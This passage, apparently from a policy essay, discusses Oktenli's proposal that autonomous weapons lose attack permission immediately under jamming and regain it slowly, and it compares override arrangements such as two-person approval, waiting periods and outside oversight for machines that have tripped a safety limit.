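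He gives the example of a loitering munition that loses its radio link and satellite navigation while smoke obscures its view. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or one clean position reading arrives. If a single good reading restores full permission, the enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by briefly letting clean data through. Permission might also switch on and off repeatedly as readings hover around a threshold.

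Engineers prevent this kind of flickering in ordinary machines by setting different thresholds for stopping and restarting. A battery could trip at 60 °C but allow a reset only after every cell had stayed below 55 °C for ten minutes. Oktenli wants something similar for weapons, in four steps:

- designers state what evidence the weapon needs for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking;
- a failure removes permission at once, but recovery requires evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator, or some combination of these;
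- permission applies only to the evidence that earned it, and lapses if, for example, the target track or the software version changes;
- testers attack the recovery process itself, using jamming and decoys to see whether permission returns too early.

Oktenli doesn't propose one recovery time for all weapons, because a system defending against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. He says a Pentagon testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack but doesn't make the weapon's changing permissions a standard measurement.

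Oktenli himself raises the obvious objection that an enemy could stay safe from the weapon by jamming it continuously. He replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving the weapon with full authority would only let it attack on bad information, without defeating the jamming. He would have designers decide beforehand what the weapon may still do while jammed, such as navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a designated area. It might also keep permission to attack certain targets if several independent onboard sensors agree.

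Like his earlier proposal, this one suits attack better than defence. For a weapon defending a ship, the outcome depends on whether the enemy can jam all the independent sensors at once.

Slow recovery also makes brief jamming more useful to an enemy who only wants the weapon to hold its fire. Suppose permission returns after 30 seconds of unbroken clean data. One second of interference every 30 seconds could then block attacks indefinitely, with the jammer off about 97 per cent of the time. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming is cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and treats this as a reason not to restore permission too soon. It is also a reason not to make a long run of clean data the only way to restore permission. Confirmation from a second kind of sensor, or approval from an operator over a working link, could end the wait earlier without trusting a single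 clean reading.

The same asymmetry could apply to changing a threshold. The battery's maker might be allowed to lower the temperature limit immediately but have to wait a week and get a second signature to raise it. This is safer only if shutting the battery down is harmless. An attacker who lowered the limit to 30 °C on a summer afternoon would cut off the hospital's battery power without overriding anything.

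### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that the machine has just tripped and that someone wants it to continue.

| Arrangement | Reckless order | Forged order | False trip | Badly set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Has no effect | Has no effect | Machine stays off until repaired | Applies until someone changes it |
| Free override | Succeeds | Succeeds if the operator believes it | Quick restart | People work around it and may never fix it |
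| Two-person approval | Fails if the second person is independent and objects | Forger must deceive or impersonate two people | Restart if both agree | Restart if both agree |
| Waiting period | Gives time to reconsider | Gives time to check with the supposed sender | Late restart | Late restart |
| Signed public record | May deter the person, but succeeds | Succeeds under a false name | Quick restart | Repeated entries may reveal the problem |
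| Override of some limits only | Fails for limits not on the list | Fails for limits not on the list | Restart only for limits on the list | Restart only for limits on the list |
| Override by an outside body | Fails if the body objects | Forger must deceive the body | Restart if the body answers in time | Restart if the body answers, and it can press for a change |
| Immediate stop, slow recovery | Can't shorten the recovery, unless an override exists | Can't shorten the recovery, unless an override exists | Longer stop | Longer stop |

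The entries come mostly from reasoning about how each arrangement works, since no one seems to have tested them against each other on a real machine. Anything that hinders a bad order also hinders a good one, so the best choice depends on which is more common and how long the machine can safely wait. A factory press can wait for a second signature and an outside inspector, but the warship with the overheating radar computer can't wait for either.

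An override helps with a badly set limit only on the day someone uses it. If the battery's limit should have been 65 °C, the battery will trip again tomorrow. Ten signed restarts at 62 °C in one summer would give the maker a reason to inspect the cells and retest the threshold. If the tests supported a higher limit, the maker could send out the same update the governor wanted on the hot afternoon, after giving the fire service a week to object.
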